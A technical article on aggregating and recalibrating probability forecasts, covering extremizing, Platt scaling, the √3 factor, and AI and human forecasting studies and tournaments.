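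Averaging log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the nth root of their product. If that mean is G, then L = log G and the extremized odds are G^a. The formula is therefore Platt scaling applied to the geometric mean of the odds, with a as the multiplier and no constant added.

Other researchers start from the ordinary average of the probabilities, p, and compute

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

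This multiplies the log-odds of p by a, so it is also Platt scaling, but applied to a different starting forecast. It needs a somewhat larger factor when the forecasts are noisy, because it also has to correct the effect of noise on the average.

Extremizing is a strictly increasing recalibration, so it leaves the average's RES and AUC unchanged and improves the forecast only by lowering REL. The crowd's better discrimination than a single member's comes from combining the members' forecasts, which happens before any extremizing.

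### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Much of the evidence that extremizing works in practice comes from the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, from September 2011 to April 2013. Five university groups competed to give the best probabilities for geopolitical events. The project began its first year with 2,246 participants and its second with 1,648, and 199 questions counted toward their scores. The researchers randomly assigned participants to conditions such as working alone or in a team, with or without training.

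The project produced the best forecasts in both years. Its researchers credit training, teamwork, the selection of superforecasters and statistical methods for combining forecasts. A later book chapter by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) lists new aggregation algorithms among five reasons for the project's success. But winning the tournament doesn't show how much extremizing contributed, because the project used all these methods together.

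Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested this more directly in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. They combined forecasts by more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events, using a log-odds formula with one parameter to estimate. The formula was more accurate than several widely used methods of combining forecasts. Having only one parameter reduces the risk of fitting the formula to chance patterns, which is important with so few events. Adding forecasters wouldn't make the estimate of the parameter much more certain, because all forecasts of the same event, such as an election, depend on a single outcome.

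These studies aren't independent, since they share several authors and draw on the same project. Analysts also have some freedom in choosing the factor, as the forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out. Someone who tries many factors on a finished set of questions will find one that improves the score, but it may not work on the next set.

Lichtendahl and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Tetlock and Gardner that extremizing helps little when a team is good at sharing information, as teams of superforecasters are. The three-clue example leads us to expect this, because each member's forecast already includes the others' clues. But superforecasters are also more skilled than other participants. If their individual forecasts contain less noise, this alone would reduce the need for extremizing.

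### Moving away from the base rate

The log-odds formula above moves forecasts away from 50%, which is right only if 50% was a reasonable forecast before anyone found evidence. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have found evidence for rain. The average should therefore move up, but because it is below 50%, the formula would push it down toward the base rate and discard some of that evidence.

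Lichtendahl and colleagues explain the improvement as a correction for double counting. Each forecaster starts from the base rate and adjusts it for the evidence. Averaging two forecasts counts the base rate twice, but the combined forecast should count it only once.

Suppose two people in the rainy region have independent evidence and both forecast a 30% chance of rain. The base rate has odds of 0.25 and 30% has odds of 0.43, so each person's evidence multiplied the odds by 1.71. Applying both pieces of evidence to the base rate gives odds of 0.25 × 1.71² = 0.73, or a 42% chance of rain. Doubling the log-odds of 30% and ignoring the base rate would give 16%.

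To correct the formula, write B for the log-odds of the base rate and multiply only the distance from it:

new log-odds = B + a(L − B) = aL + (1 − a)B

This is still Platt scaling, but with an added constant, (1 − a)B. An analyst with enough resolved questions can estimate both a and the constant, and so let the data determine the central value. Setting the constant to zero instead assumes that the central value is 50%.

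The central value is harder to choose for a mixed set of questions, because it should reflect what all the forecasters knew before they found separate evidence, which can differ for every question. If everyone knows that ministers in similar trouble resign within a week 4% of the time, and nobody has found anything else, then ten forecasts of 4% should combine to 4%. For that question, both 50% and the share of all tournament questions that resolve yes would be poor central values.

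### When to pull the average inward

Shared evidence can also mean that the average should move toward the base rate. Lichtendahl and colleagues show this with two forecasters who each see two past cases, which can be loans. Before seeing any loans, both consider every default rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Under that assumption, the chance that the next loan defaults is

(1 + number of defaults seen) / (2 + number of loans seen)

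The first forecaster sees two defaults and says 75%. The second sees one default and one repaid loan and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%.

If they saw four different loans, three defaulted and the right forecast is 4/6, or 67%, so the average should move away from the starting forecast of 50%. If instead they had one loan in common, that loan must have defaulted, because the first forecaster saw only defaults. Together they then saw three loans, two of which defaulted, and the right forecast is 3/5, or 60%. The average counted the shared default twice, so it should move toward 50%.

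Overlap doesn't always have this effect. If the forecasters had one loan in common and both said 75%, all three loans defaulted. The right forecast is then 4/5, or 80%, which is closer to 1 than their average, so a fixed factor can't produce both this correction and the previous one.

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested a method that allows both. Their data covered 1,056,724 home loans, of which 8.5% defaulted, and 72,983 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. They combined the forecasts of three machine-learning models: a regularized logistic regression, a random forest and a set of boosted decision trees. They trained and tested the methods on different parts of the data.

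| Method | Log score, loans | Log score, cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single model | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
| Plain average | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Weighted average | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| Weighted average with Ranjan and Gneiting's correction | 0.2359 | 0.2953 |
| Log-odds formula | 0.2329 | 0.2928 |
| Lichtendahl and colleagues' method | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

Lichtendahl and colleagues' method moved the average away from the base rate in about 80% of cases and toward it in the rest. It had the best score on both datasets, but better weights alone gave most of its improvement over the plain average. It beat the weighted average by only 0.0003 for loans and 0.0007 for cars. They also chose one of the method's settings by its score on the test data, which may account for some of this lead.

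Ranjan and Gneiting's correction, which passes the weighted average through an S-shaped curve, made the log score worse on both datasets. The AUC didn't change, so the log score got worse because calibration did. Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that existing methods such as this one handle the base rate badly, which matters when the base rate is far from 50%, as it was here.

### Where the factor √3 comes from

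Fitting a factor requires resolved questions. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for one that an analyst could use without any. They assumed that the analyst knows the prior, meaning the forecast before any expert's evidence, but not how the experts' evidence overlaps. Their formula is

combined forecast = prior + d × (average − prior)

The factor d is 1.29 for two experts, 1.42 for three and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of experts grows. It multiplies the distance from a known prior in the forecast's own units, not in log-odds.

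The two corrections can give very different results:

| Average | Prior | √3 times the distance from the prior | √3 times the log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 50% | 85% | 81% |
| 90% | 50% | 119% | 98% |
| 30% | 20% | 37% | 19% |

The second row contains an impossible probability because Neyman and Roughgarden's formula applies to any numerical quantity, such as economic growth, and doesn't keep forecasts between 0 and 1. In the third row, the two corrections move the average in opposite directions.

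Extremizing by their factor guarantees a minimum reduction in squared error relative to the prior, measured as a share of the reduction possible for someone who knows all the evidence and how it fits together. With two experts, the extremized average achieves at least 76.0% of that reduction, compared with at least 70.6% for the plain average. With five experts, the guarantees are 41.2% and 33.6%. The factor is a compromise, because the best factor is 1 when all k experts have the same evidence but can be as high as k when each has a separate, independent part of the answer.

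In the three-clue example, using the compromise factor of 1.42 for three experts improves the Brier score from 0.188 to 0.172 when the clues are independent, and worsens it from 0.210 to 0.217 when all three people have the same clue. An analyst who considers the two cases equally likely would expect the factor to improve the score on average.

The guarantee also requires each additional expert's evidence to add less when more is already known. This excludes evidence that is useful only in combination. Suppose an event happens if two fair coins show different faces, and each of two experts sees a different coin. Both should forecast 50%, and no method of extremizing can recover the answer from those forecasts, although the experts together know it.

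*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* applied Neyman and Roughgarden's result to log-odds on Metaculus questions, with the caveat that it might not apply there. Alur and colleagues' AIA Forecaster also multiplies log-odds by a fixed √3. Such a correction may work well in practice, but Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee doesn't cover it, so it has to be tested on its own record.

### Averages of AI forecasts

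A crowd of AI forecasters usually shares more evidence than a crowd of people. Ten runs of one language model have the same training data and usually the same prompt. If they search the web, they may find different articles, but they are likely to choose similar search terms and trust similar sources. The formula for calibrated forecasters shows how quickly the case for extremizing weakens as their forecasts become more alike:

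| Correlation between forecasts | Best multiplier, 10 forecasts | Best multiplier, 100 forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3.57 | 4.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

When forecasts are highly correlated, adding more runs hardly changes the multiplier, because the additional runs contain little new evidence. Li and colleagues found high correlations between different models, but they measured correlations between squared errors, not between forecasts, so their figures can't go directly into this table. These correlations do suggest that using several models doesn't guarantee independent evidence.

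Even the multipliers in the table may be too high for repeated runs, because they assume that runs disagree only when they have different evidence. Suppose ten runs have the same evidence and differ only by random noise. If their shared, calibrated forecast has a variance of 0.04 and the noise in each run adds 0.01, the correlation between runs is 0.8. For that correlation, the table gives a multiplier of 1.22. But each run is overconfident because of its noise, so its best multiplier is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. Averaging removes most of the noise and raises the best multiplier to 0.04/0.041, or 0.98, so the average needs only a very slight correction inward.

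Baron and colleagues explain that averaging probabilities also pulls forecasts toward 50% if the noise is in log-odds. The developer can avoid most of this effect by using the median or averaging log-odds, and may then have little reason to extremize.

Pushing the average of a language model's forecasts toward 0 or 1 can also help if each run hedges, as Alur and colleagues found. The average will then be underconfident even when all the runs have identical evidence, and a single run would need the correction too. A developer with enough resolved questions can check for this by fitting one correction factor for single runs and another for their average. Hedging is the likely cause if both factors are well above 1 and about equal, while averaging itself is the cause if only the average needs a factor above 1.

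In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), an early test of a mixed crowd of models, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between this combined forecast and that of 925 people in a three-month tournament. With only 31 questions, the test could have missed a moderate difference, and the models are long out of date.

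The models' forecasts in that crowd were above 50% on average, although the questions split almost evenly between yes and no. Extremizing around 50% would have made this bias worse. If a crowd's average forecast is 60% for events that happen half the time, tripling the log-odds raises it to 77%. Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share, and extremizing amplifies that error just as it would amplify real evidence.

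The 2024 Metaculus tournaments couldn't isolate the effect of averaging either. A cleaner test would score single runs, averages of runs from one model, and averages across models, all on the same questions, with any extremizing factor fixed before the questions resolve.

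## When does recalibrating an AI forecaster's probabilities help?

Extremizing by √3 is recalibration with a factor chosen in advance. A developer with enough resolved questions can instead use them to estimate the correction. Either method can make forecasts worse. In two studies from the same laboratory, the same factor improved one AI forecaster's predictions and worsened another's.

### Fitting a correction

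Platt scaling changes every forecast by the same rule:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

To find a and b, the developer collects forecasts with known outcomes, excluding questions used to build the forecaster, and chooses the values that give the best average log score. This is logistic regression with one input, the log-odds of the forecast. The multiplier a works like the extremizing factor. Gupta and Ramdas explain that a positive b raises forecasts that are too low across the whole range. Because the method estimates only two numbers, it works even when there are few resolved questions.

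Temperature scaling fixes b at zero and estimates only a. It needs even less data, but it always leaves a 50% forecast at 50%, so it can't correct a forecaster whose probabilities are too high at every level.

Isotonic regression applies the merging algorithm described earlier to resolved questions, which produces a staircase of observed frequencies. It then replaces each new forecast with the height of the step it falls on. The staircase can follow any rising curve, while Platt scaling can only fit a straight line in log-odds. But each step depends only on the outcomes in its own group, so isotonic regression needs many more resolved questions than Platt scaling. For example, if the five highest forecasts in the sample all came true, the top step is 100%, and one later miss there makes the log score infinite.

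The table shows each correction applied to forecaster B's 200 questions from the earlier example. There, 10% of the events that B gave a 35% chance happened, as did 70% of those it gave a 55% chance.

| Correction | 35% becomes | 55% becomes | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35% | 55% | 0.1925 |
| Fixed factor of √3 | 25.5% | 58.6% | 0.1685 |
| Temperature scaling (a = 3.69) | 9.3% | 67.7% | 0.1503 |
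| Platt scaling (a = 3.71, b = 0.10) | 10% | 70% | 0.1500 |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 70% | 0.1500 |

The fixed factor needs no resolved questions, but it makes the same change whether or not the forecasts are already calibrated. Forecaster C's probabilities of 15% and 65% were already calibrated. The fitted methods would leave them unchanged, while the fixed factor of √3 would worsen C's Brier score from 0.1775 to 0.187.

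### The midpoint test

A developer can check a proposed correction one group of forecasts at a time. Suppose the correction moves a group from p to p′, and a fraction f of the events happen. The group's Brier score changes by

(p′ − f)² − (p − f)² = (p′ − p)(p′ + p − 2f)

The correction improves the score only when the observed frequency f lies more than halfway from the old forecast p to the new forecast p′. If the correction raises the forecasts, f must be greater than (p + p′)/2, and if it lowers them, f must be less than that midpoint.

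For a factor of √3, the test gives these thresholds:

| Forecast | After scaling | Frequency must exceed | Cost if already calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 0.001 |
| 60% | 66.9% | 63.4% | 0.005 |
| 70% | 81.3% | 75.6% | 0.013 |
| 80% | 91.7% | 85.8% | 0.014 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 0.006 |
| 95% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 0.002 |

Forecasts below 50% mirror these, so 40% becomes 33.1%, and the frequency must be below 36.6% for recalibration to help. The last column also gives the gain when the new probability is exactly right.

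Multiplying a forecaster's log odds by √3 improves its score only if its forecasts are underconfident by enough. If events given 60% happen 62% of the time, the forecaster is slightly underconfident, but the adjustment raises 60% to about 67% and makes the score worse. The requirement is stricter under the log score for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Moving 95% to 99.4% improves the log score only if the events happen more than 97.9% of the time.

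Alur and colleagues give two examples of what they call hedging by a language model, and the test gives a different result for each. In one, the model forecast whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later. It estimated that the record had about a 0.13% chance of being broken each week, but lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Scaling raises the 97% to 99.8%, and the midpoint between the two is 98.4%. If the model's own weekly estimate was right, the record had about a 99.4% chance of surviving the month, which is above the midpoint, so scaling helps.

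In the other example, the model gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over a month, and put the share of past months in which such indices had risen at about 61%. The index did rise, but one rise doesn't show that 60% was too cautious. Scaling would raise the forecast to 66.9%, which would improve the average score only if such indices rose in more than 63.4% of months, and the model's own figure of about 61% is below that.

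### The AIA Forecaster

The best-known use of the √3 factor is in the AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at Bridgewater AIA Labs. The system averages the forecasts of ten agents running on OpenAI's o3 model. A supervising agent's forecast replaces that average only if that agent reports high confidence in the change. The system then applies Platt scaling with a = √3 and b = 0 to the result. The researchers tested these steps on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024.

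| Forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |
| After √3 scaling | 0.1076 |

The report compares the scaled score of 0.1076 with the plain average's 0.1140, but doesn't make clear whether the scaled forecasts include the supervisor's changes. One passage describes scaling the plain average, yet the finished system, which includes the supervisor, has the same score. Scaling alone therefore improved the score by between 0.0049 and 0.0064. A related result supports this range: multiplying the ten runs' average log-odds by √3, without a supervisor, scored 0.1085, which is 0.0055 better than the plain average.

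Most of the gain came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. The factor moves these forecasts furthest, and for the improvement to be this large, the observed frequencies must mostly have been well past the midpoints.

Alur and colleagues also fitted corrections on either the other questions in the same benchmark or an older forecasting dataset. Without correction, the score was 0.1140.

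| Method | Fixed √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on the other dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line (least squares) | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling kept about half of its gain when the parameters came from the other dataset. Isotonic regression kept about a seventh, which suggests that much of its step function fitted only the questions it was derived from. The fixed factor did almost as well as the parameters fitted on the benchmark itself, so √3 happened to be close to right for this system on these questions. The researchers report the effect of scaling only for this benchmark. They also tested the system on 1,610 harder questions from prediction markets, where it did worse than the market price (0.1258 against 0.1106), but they don't give its unscaled score there.

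### Scaling the superforecasters too

Before scaling, the AIA Forecaster was behind the superforecasters, with or without its supervisor. After scaling, it was ahead by 0.0034, but that lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The test accounts for chance in which questions were chosen but not for variation between runs of the system. On an updated set of 602 questions, the system scored 0.1099 and the superforecasters 0.1152, where lower is better (p = 0.09). On the 76 questions from the original set that came from prediction markets, the superforecasters were slightly ahead, with 0.0740 against the system's 0.0753.

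Comparing a recalibrated AI forecaster with an uncorrected human crowd is unfair, because the crowd's median forecast may be underconfident too. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which Phan and colleagues claimed that their system beat a human crowd. Platt scaling improved the system's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, better than the crowd's 0.0952, but nobody scaled the crowd's forecasts. The system also showed no advantage on a different set of questions.

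Alur and colleagues scaled the superforecasters' forecasts by a range of factors. The best factor was 1.72, but the AIA Forecaster, with its factor of √3 (about 1.73), still scored better. The comparison favoured the superforecasters, because their factor was the best in hindsight and the system's was not. The researchers don't report whether the system's remaining lead was significant.

The superforecasters needed almost the same correction as the language model on the same questions, without having been through its training. So the hedging that Alur and colleagues say the model learned in training may not fully explain why its forecasts needed spreading out. Combining several forecasts may be part of the reason in both cases, and so may the questions, if they turned out to be more predictable than either group expected. The best factor for the AIA Forecaster was 2.27, so the model may well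 have hedged too.

All of this evidence comes from past events. If the search tool leaked later news, scaling could look better than it is, because a forecast that benefits from a leak is nearly always on the right side of 50%. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results contained some later information. When they removed every response that their checking program flagged, the Brier score changed by only 0.0002, but they ran that check on unscaled forecasts. Metaculus considers their work the most careful of the claims to have matched superforecasters, but doesn't accept tests on past events as conclusive.

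### The same factor on a newer model

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same correction to a forecaster that ran GPT-5.1 with web search. They used 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, and gave equal weight to the set from prediction markets and the set from public data series. This time, scaling made the Brier score worse, while averaging ten runs improved it.

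| Forecast | Brier score | Error between a question and its negation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 0.1517 | 0.047 |
| One run after √3 scaling | 0.1542 | 0.076 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1417 | 0.011 |

The last column shows the consistency error. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, and the error is the average squared distance from that total. In a single run, the total was typically off by about 22 percentage points. Scaling increased the squared error by 61%, and averaging reduced it by 76%.

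If a forecaster's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 100%, they still do after scaling. With a factor of √3, for example, 60% and 40% become 66.9% and 33.1%. But if the forecaster gives 60% to the event and 50% to its negation, scaling raises the total from 110% to about 117%, because it increases the 60% and leaves the 50% unchanged. The same factor widens small gaps between forecasts that lie roughly between 24% and 76%, and narrows small gaps between forecasts closer to 0% or 100%.

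Yuan and colleagues tried to remove such contradictions without losing accuracy. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as the negation and stricter or looser versions of the event. GPT-5.1 forecast them all, and a smaller model trained on past outcomes revised the probabilities using the forecasts and the reasoning behind them. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3% to 0.1375, although the lead over the ten-run average was not significant (p = 0.21). The improvement was only 2.7% when the smaller model was given the questions and probabilities without the reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from evidence in the reasoning, which no form of Platt scaling could use because it adjusts only the probabilities.

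### Why the results differ

The two studies scaled different things. In the AIA Forecaster, scaling came after ten runs had been combined. Yuan and colleagues scaled a single run. (One passage in their appendix calls the scaled forecasts ensemble means, but the paper defines them as the first of the ten runs, and their score before scaling is the single-run score.)

Single runs contain more random error than averages of several runs, and the size of that error can be estimated roughly from the published scores. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of the variance between them, and the Brier score falls by the amount of variance removed. The fall of 0.0100 for GPT-5.1 implies that a run typically differed from the model's own average by about 10 percentage points. For the AIA Forecaster, the fall of 0.0042 implies a difference of about 7 points for one run and about 2 points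 for the average of ten.

This affects scaling. For example, a model that hedges might give events with an 80% chance of happening an average probability of 70% across its runs.

| Forecasts before scaling | Brier score before | Brier score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of many runs, 70% | 0.170 | 0.160 |
| Single runs, half at 60% and half at 80% | 0.180 | 0.175 |
| Single runs, half at 50% and half at 90% | 0.210 | 0.221 |

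The runs in the middle row differ from their average by 10 points, as GPT-5.1's typically did. Noise of that size halves the benefit of scaling in this example. The noise in the last row makes scaling harmful, because scaling moves the 90% forecasts to 97.8% for events that happen 80% of the time. Real noise varies between questions, so some of GPT-5.1's questions may resemble the last row. Even so, noise probably explains only part of the difference.

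The models and prompts also differed. GPT-5.1 is newer than o3 and may hedge less. Yuan and colleagues told it that it was a well-calibrated forecaster and that its score would penalize overconfidence, though Alur and colleagues had found that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging. The questions were probably harder too, since GPT-5.1 scored 0.1417 even with ten runs averaged. Fewer groups pass the midpoint test on harder questions.

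Scaling the average of the ten runs for each question would separate these explanations, but Yuan and colleagues didn't report that result. They also didn't test whether chance could explain the increase from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

The result also doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was overconfident. The observed frequencies may have been between the original forecasts and the midpoints, in which case a factor smaller than √3 would have helped. The paper calls its correction Platt scaling, but nobody fitted it to this forecaster. Yuan and colleagues could have tested the method more fairly by estimating the factor from their training set of resolved questions, which covered March 2025 to February 2026.

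### When conditions change

A fitted correction can go out of date when the developer changes the model or when events start to follow a different pattern. Gupta and Ramdas address this with online Platt scaling, which adjusts a and b slightly after every outcome. Unlike a fixed correction, it can give different new values to two equal forecasts made months apart, so it may improve discrimination as well as calibration.

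In one of their simulations, the share of "yes" outcomes fell steadily from 95% to 5%. A model trained on the first 1,000 cases became less and less accurate, but the corrected forecasts followed the change. In another simulation, the original model eventually gave higher probabilities to cases that were less likely to be "yes", and the online method learned a negative value of a, which reversed the predictions.

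Gupta and Ramdas also tested the method on four public datasets. One records which of 12,000 bank customers signed up for a savings product, and they sorted the customers roughly by age to create a gradual change in the data. Online scaling had a lower calibration error than a correction fitted once, and adding the calibeating step described earlier usually lowered the error further. But refitting ordinary Platt scaling at regular intervals, every 500 customers in the bank data, did almost as well on all four datasets. The online method had a clear advantage over periodic refitting only in simulations.

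Gupta and Ramdas also prove that online scaling does nearly as well in the long run as the best fixed values of a and b, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. For corrections about the size of √3, the proof guarantees only that the average log score will be no more than 0.38 worse after 1,000 questions and 0.006 worse after 100,000. Always forecasting 50% gives a log score of 0.69, so the guarantee is of little use for a forecasting tournament, although the method usually does much better than its worst case.

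None of these experiments involved language models, and each outcome arrived before the next forecast. An AI forecaster may wait months for a question to resolve, and the questions that resolve early are not typical. Among questions about whether something will happen by December, those that resolve in the first month mostly resolve yes, because a question usually can't resolve no until the deadline. Recalibrating on these alone would push every forecast upward.

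### What bot makers report

Developers who enter bots in Metaculus's tournaments disagree about recalibration. In its 2026 review, Metaculus recommends Platt scaling and reports that it improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from two quarterly tournaments (p < 0.001). This is more than twice the AIA Forecaster's gain.

The survey after the Spring 2026 tournament seems to contradict this. Metaculus reports that bots that extremized their forecasts tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.30 across 41 bots. The p-value was 0.055, but Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots, and the result was far from significant after adjusting for the number of tests. The sample was also unusual. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* reports that 30 of the 48 developers in the analysis had won prize money, in a tournament with about 180 bots.

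Both findings can be right. Extremizing always moves forecasts away from 50%, while fitted Platt scaling can move them in either direction. If the bots were overconfident, a fitted correction would help by moving their forecasts toward 50%. The scores also differ, since the tournament ranks bots by a measure based on the log score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

Some bot makers limit the damage from such mistakes by capping, which means keeping forecasts within set upper and lower limits. Among prize winners surveyed after the Fall 2025 tournament, capping had one of the strongest correlations with success, at 0.48. In spring, the correlation was −0.03 across all the bots in the analysis. The two groups aren't identical, but the change is a reason to be cautious about any single correlation from these surveys.

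In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers*, developers are mostly negative about extremizing. One finished 20th in the fall with a simple bot, then added extremizing, blending with the crowd's forecast and several other features, and fell to about 63rd. Another dropped a fixed correction halfway through the season because it seemed to do more harm than good, and a third tried extremizing and removed it. But one wrote that "calibration worked" and that adjusting the model's answers afterwards was valuable. Few developers could compare versions of a bot on the same questions, and the one who fell to 63rd had changed too much at once to know what caused the drop.

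One developer switched to Claude Opus 4.6 mid-season and found it overconfident. A recalibration factor chosen to correct an underconfident model would have made the overconfidence worse.

### Conditions for using a correction

The resolved forecasts used for fitting should come from the same stage of the same system as the forecasts that need correcting. A correction factor estimated from single runs is wrong for the average of those runs, and a new model or search method requires a new estimate. The questions should also be similar. The AIA Forecaster gained only half as much from recalibration when the parameters came from another dataset.

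The developer also needs enough questions to tell improvement from luck. Suppose every forecast is 70% or 30%. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 improves the Brier score by 0.055 when the forecast is on the right side of 50% and worsens it by 0.170 when it isn't. If the scaled probabilities are exactly right, the average gain is 0.013, and the developer needs about 200 independent questions for that gain to be twice its standard error. A gain half as large would take roughly four times as many. The test questions should be later than the ones used for fitting.

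With fewer questions than that, a smaller factor is safer. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.2 moves 70% to 73.4%, which helps if events forecast at 70% happen more than 71.7% of the time. This smaller factor achieves about half the gain of √3 if √3 would have been exactly right, and does less than a tenth of the damage √3 would do if the forecasts were already calibrated.

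## When does recalibration hide a real weakness?

Recalibration can improve a forecaster's scores on new questions without fixing its main weakness. A strictly increasing correction lowers REL but can't raise resolution (RES). A developer who reports only the calibration of the corrected forecasts therefore leaves out resolution, which the correction could not have improved.

### Forecasts with no information

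If a forecaster picks 90% or 10% at random for each question, and 40% of the events happen, then events happen 40% of the time after either forecast. The 90% forecasts are off by 50 points and the 10% forecasts by 30, which gives an ECE of 0.40. Platt scaling fitted on a long record would multiply the log-odds by zero and add a constant that turns every forecast into 40%.

| Forecasts | ECE | REL | RES | Brier score | AUC |
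| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Calibration is now perfect and the Brier score has fallen by about 40%, although the forecaster still knows nothing about any question. RES and the AUC expose this. So does the skill score, which compares the Brier score with that of a constant base-rate forecast:

skill score = 1 − Brier score / UNC

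Here it rises from −0.71 to 0, and no correction based on these forecasts can raise it further.

Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, call this "bucket collapse", because the correction squeezes all the forecasts into one bin. They studied three models that write computer code, all now obsolete, and tested whether each model's confidence predicted that its code was correct. The measures of confidence included the probability the model assigned to its own output and the confidence it stated when asked. Three of GPT-3.5's results on completing single lines of code show how little the original ECE reveals about what a measure is worth:

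| Confidence measure | Original ECE | Original skill score | Skill score after Platt scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the whole output | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Average probability per word fragment | 0.46 | −0.87 | 0.08 |
| Stated confidence | 0.42 | −0.92 | 0.00 |

The second and third measures looked equally bad at first. Platt scaling repaired one of them, but the other contained almost nothing to repair.

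Across all tests, Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03. But only 18 of the 78 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure reached a skill score of about 0.05 or more. After scaling, those 18 had an average ECE of 0.05, worse than the overall average. Choosing a confidence measure by its ECE after scaling would therefore have tended to favor one with little skill.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a less extreme case. They gave factual and mathematical questions to five small Qwen2.5 models, so their probabilities concern whether an answer is correct, not whether a future event will happen. They compared the model's stated confidence, the agreement among ten sampled answers, and a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity before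 it answers. On all the test questions available for each signal, the ECE was between 0.036 and 0.043, and the differences could easily be chance. The results were clearer on the 842 questions that had all three signals:

| Signal | ECE | REL | RES | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

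Agreement had the worst expected calibration error (ECE), but it had twice the resolution of stated confidence and the best Brier score. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate.

These signals had apparently already been recalibrated. Ghosh and colleagues mention calibration within each combination of model and question set, but they don't describe the method. This step may have added some of the RES. The correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 before calibration to 0.83 after it, mostly because some combinations were harder than others.

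Correcting each field separately can make even the random forecaster appear to discriminate. Suppose half the questions come from a field in which 20% of events happen, and half from one in which 60% do. The corrections would turn every forecast into 20% in the first field and 60% in the second. Over the whole set, RES would rise from 0 to 0.04 and the Brier score would fall from 0.24 to 0.20. That gain would come entirely from knowing which field each question belongs to. Computing RES or the AUC within each field reveals this, because RES would still be 0 and the AUC 0.5.

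### Errors that cancel

A forecaster can also be underconfident in one field and overconfident in another. Suppose it makes equal numbers of 70% forecasts about economics and diplomacy, and 85% of the economic events happen but only 55% of the diplomatic ones do. Overall, 70% of the events happen, so the calibration curve looks perfect and a correction fitted on the whole record changes nothing, even though the forecasts are 15 points off in each field. Correcting each field separately would lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.1875.

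Recalibration can create such a record. If the forecaster had originally said 60% in both fields, the economic forecasts would have been 25 points too low and the diplomatic ones 5 points too high. A single correction that raised them all to 70% would improve the overall Brier score by 0.01 and reduce the ECE to 0. But it would worsen the Brier score on the diplomatic forecasts by 0.02, so someone who needed only those would have been better off with the original numbers.

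The largest study of forecasts by field covers human crowds. Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, in 12 fields over ten years. They published the results in *PNAS* in October 2026, after a preprint titled *The knowability of the future*. Overall, events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. However, the abstract, as quoted in Alex Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), also mentions systematic over- and underestimation in "highly consequential areas".

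According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study, the crowds overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. Ordinary Platt scaling adds the same constant to the log-odds of every forecast, but conflict questions need a negative constant and election questions a positive one, so a correction fitted on all the questions together would suit neither. AI forecasters may have different biases from human crowds, although those with access to market prices could copy the markets' errors.

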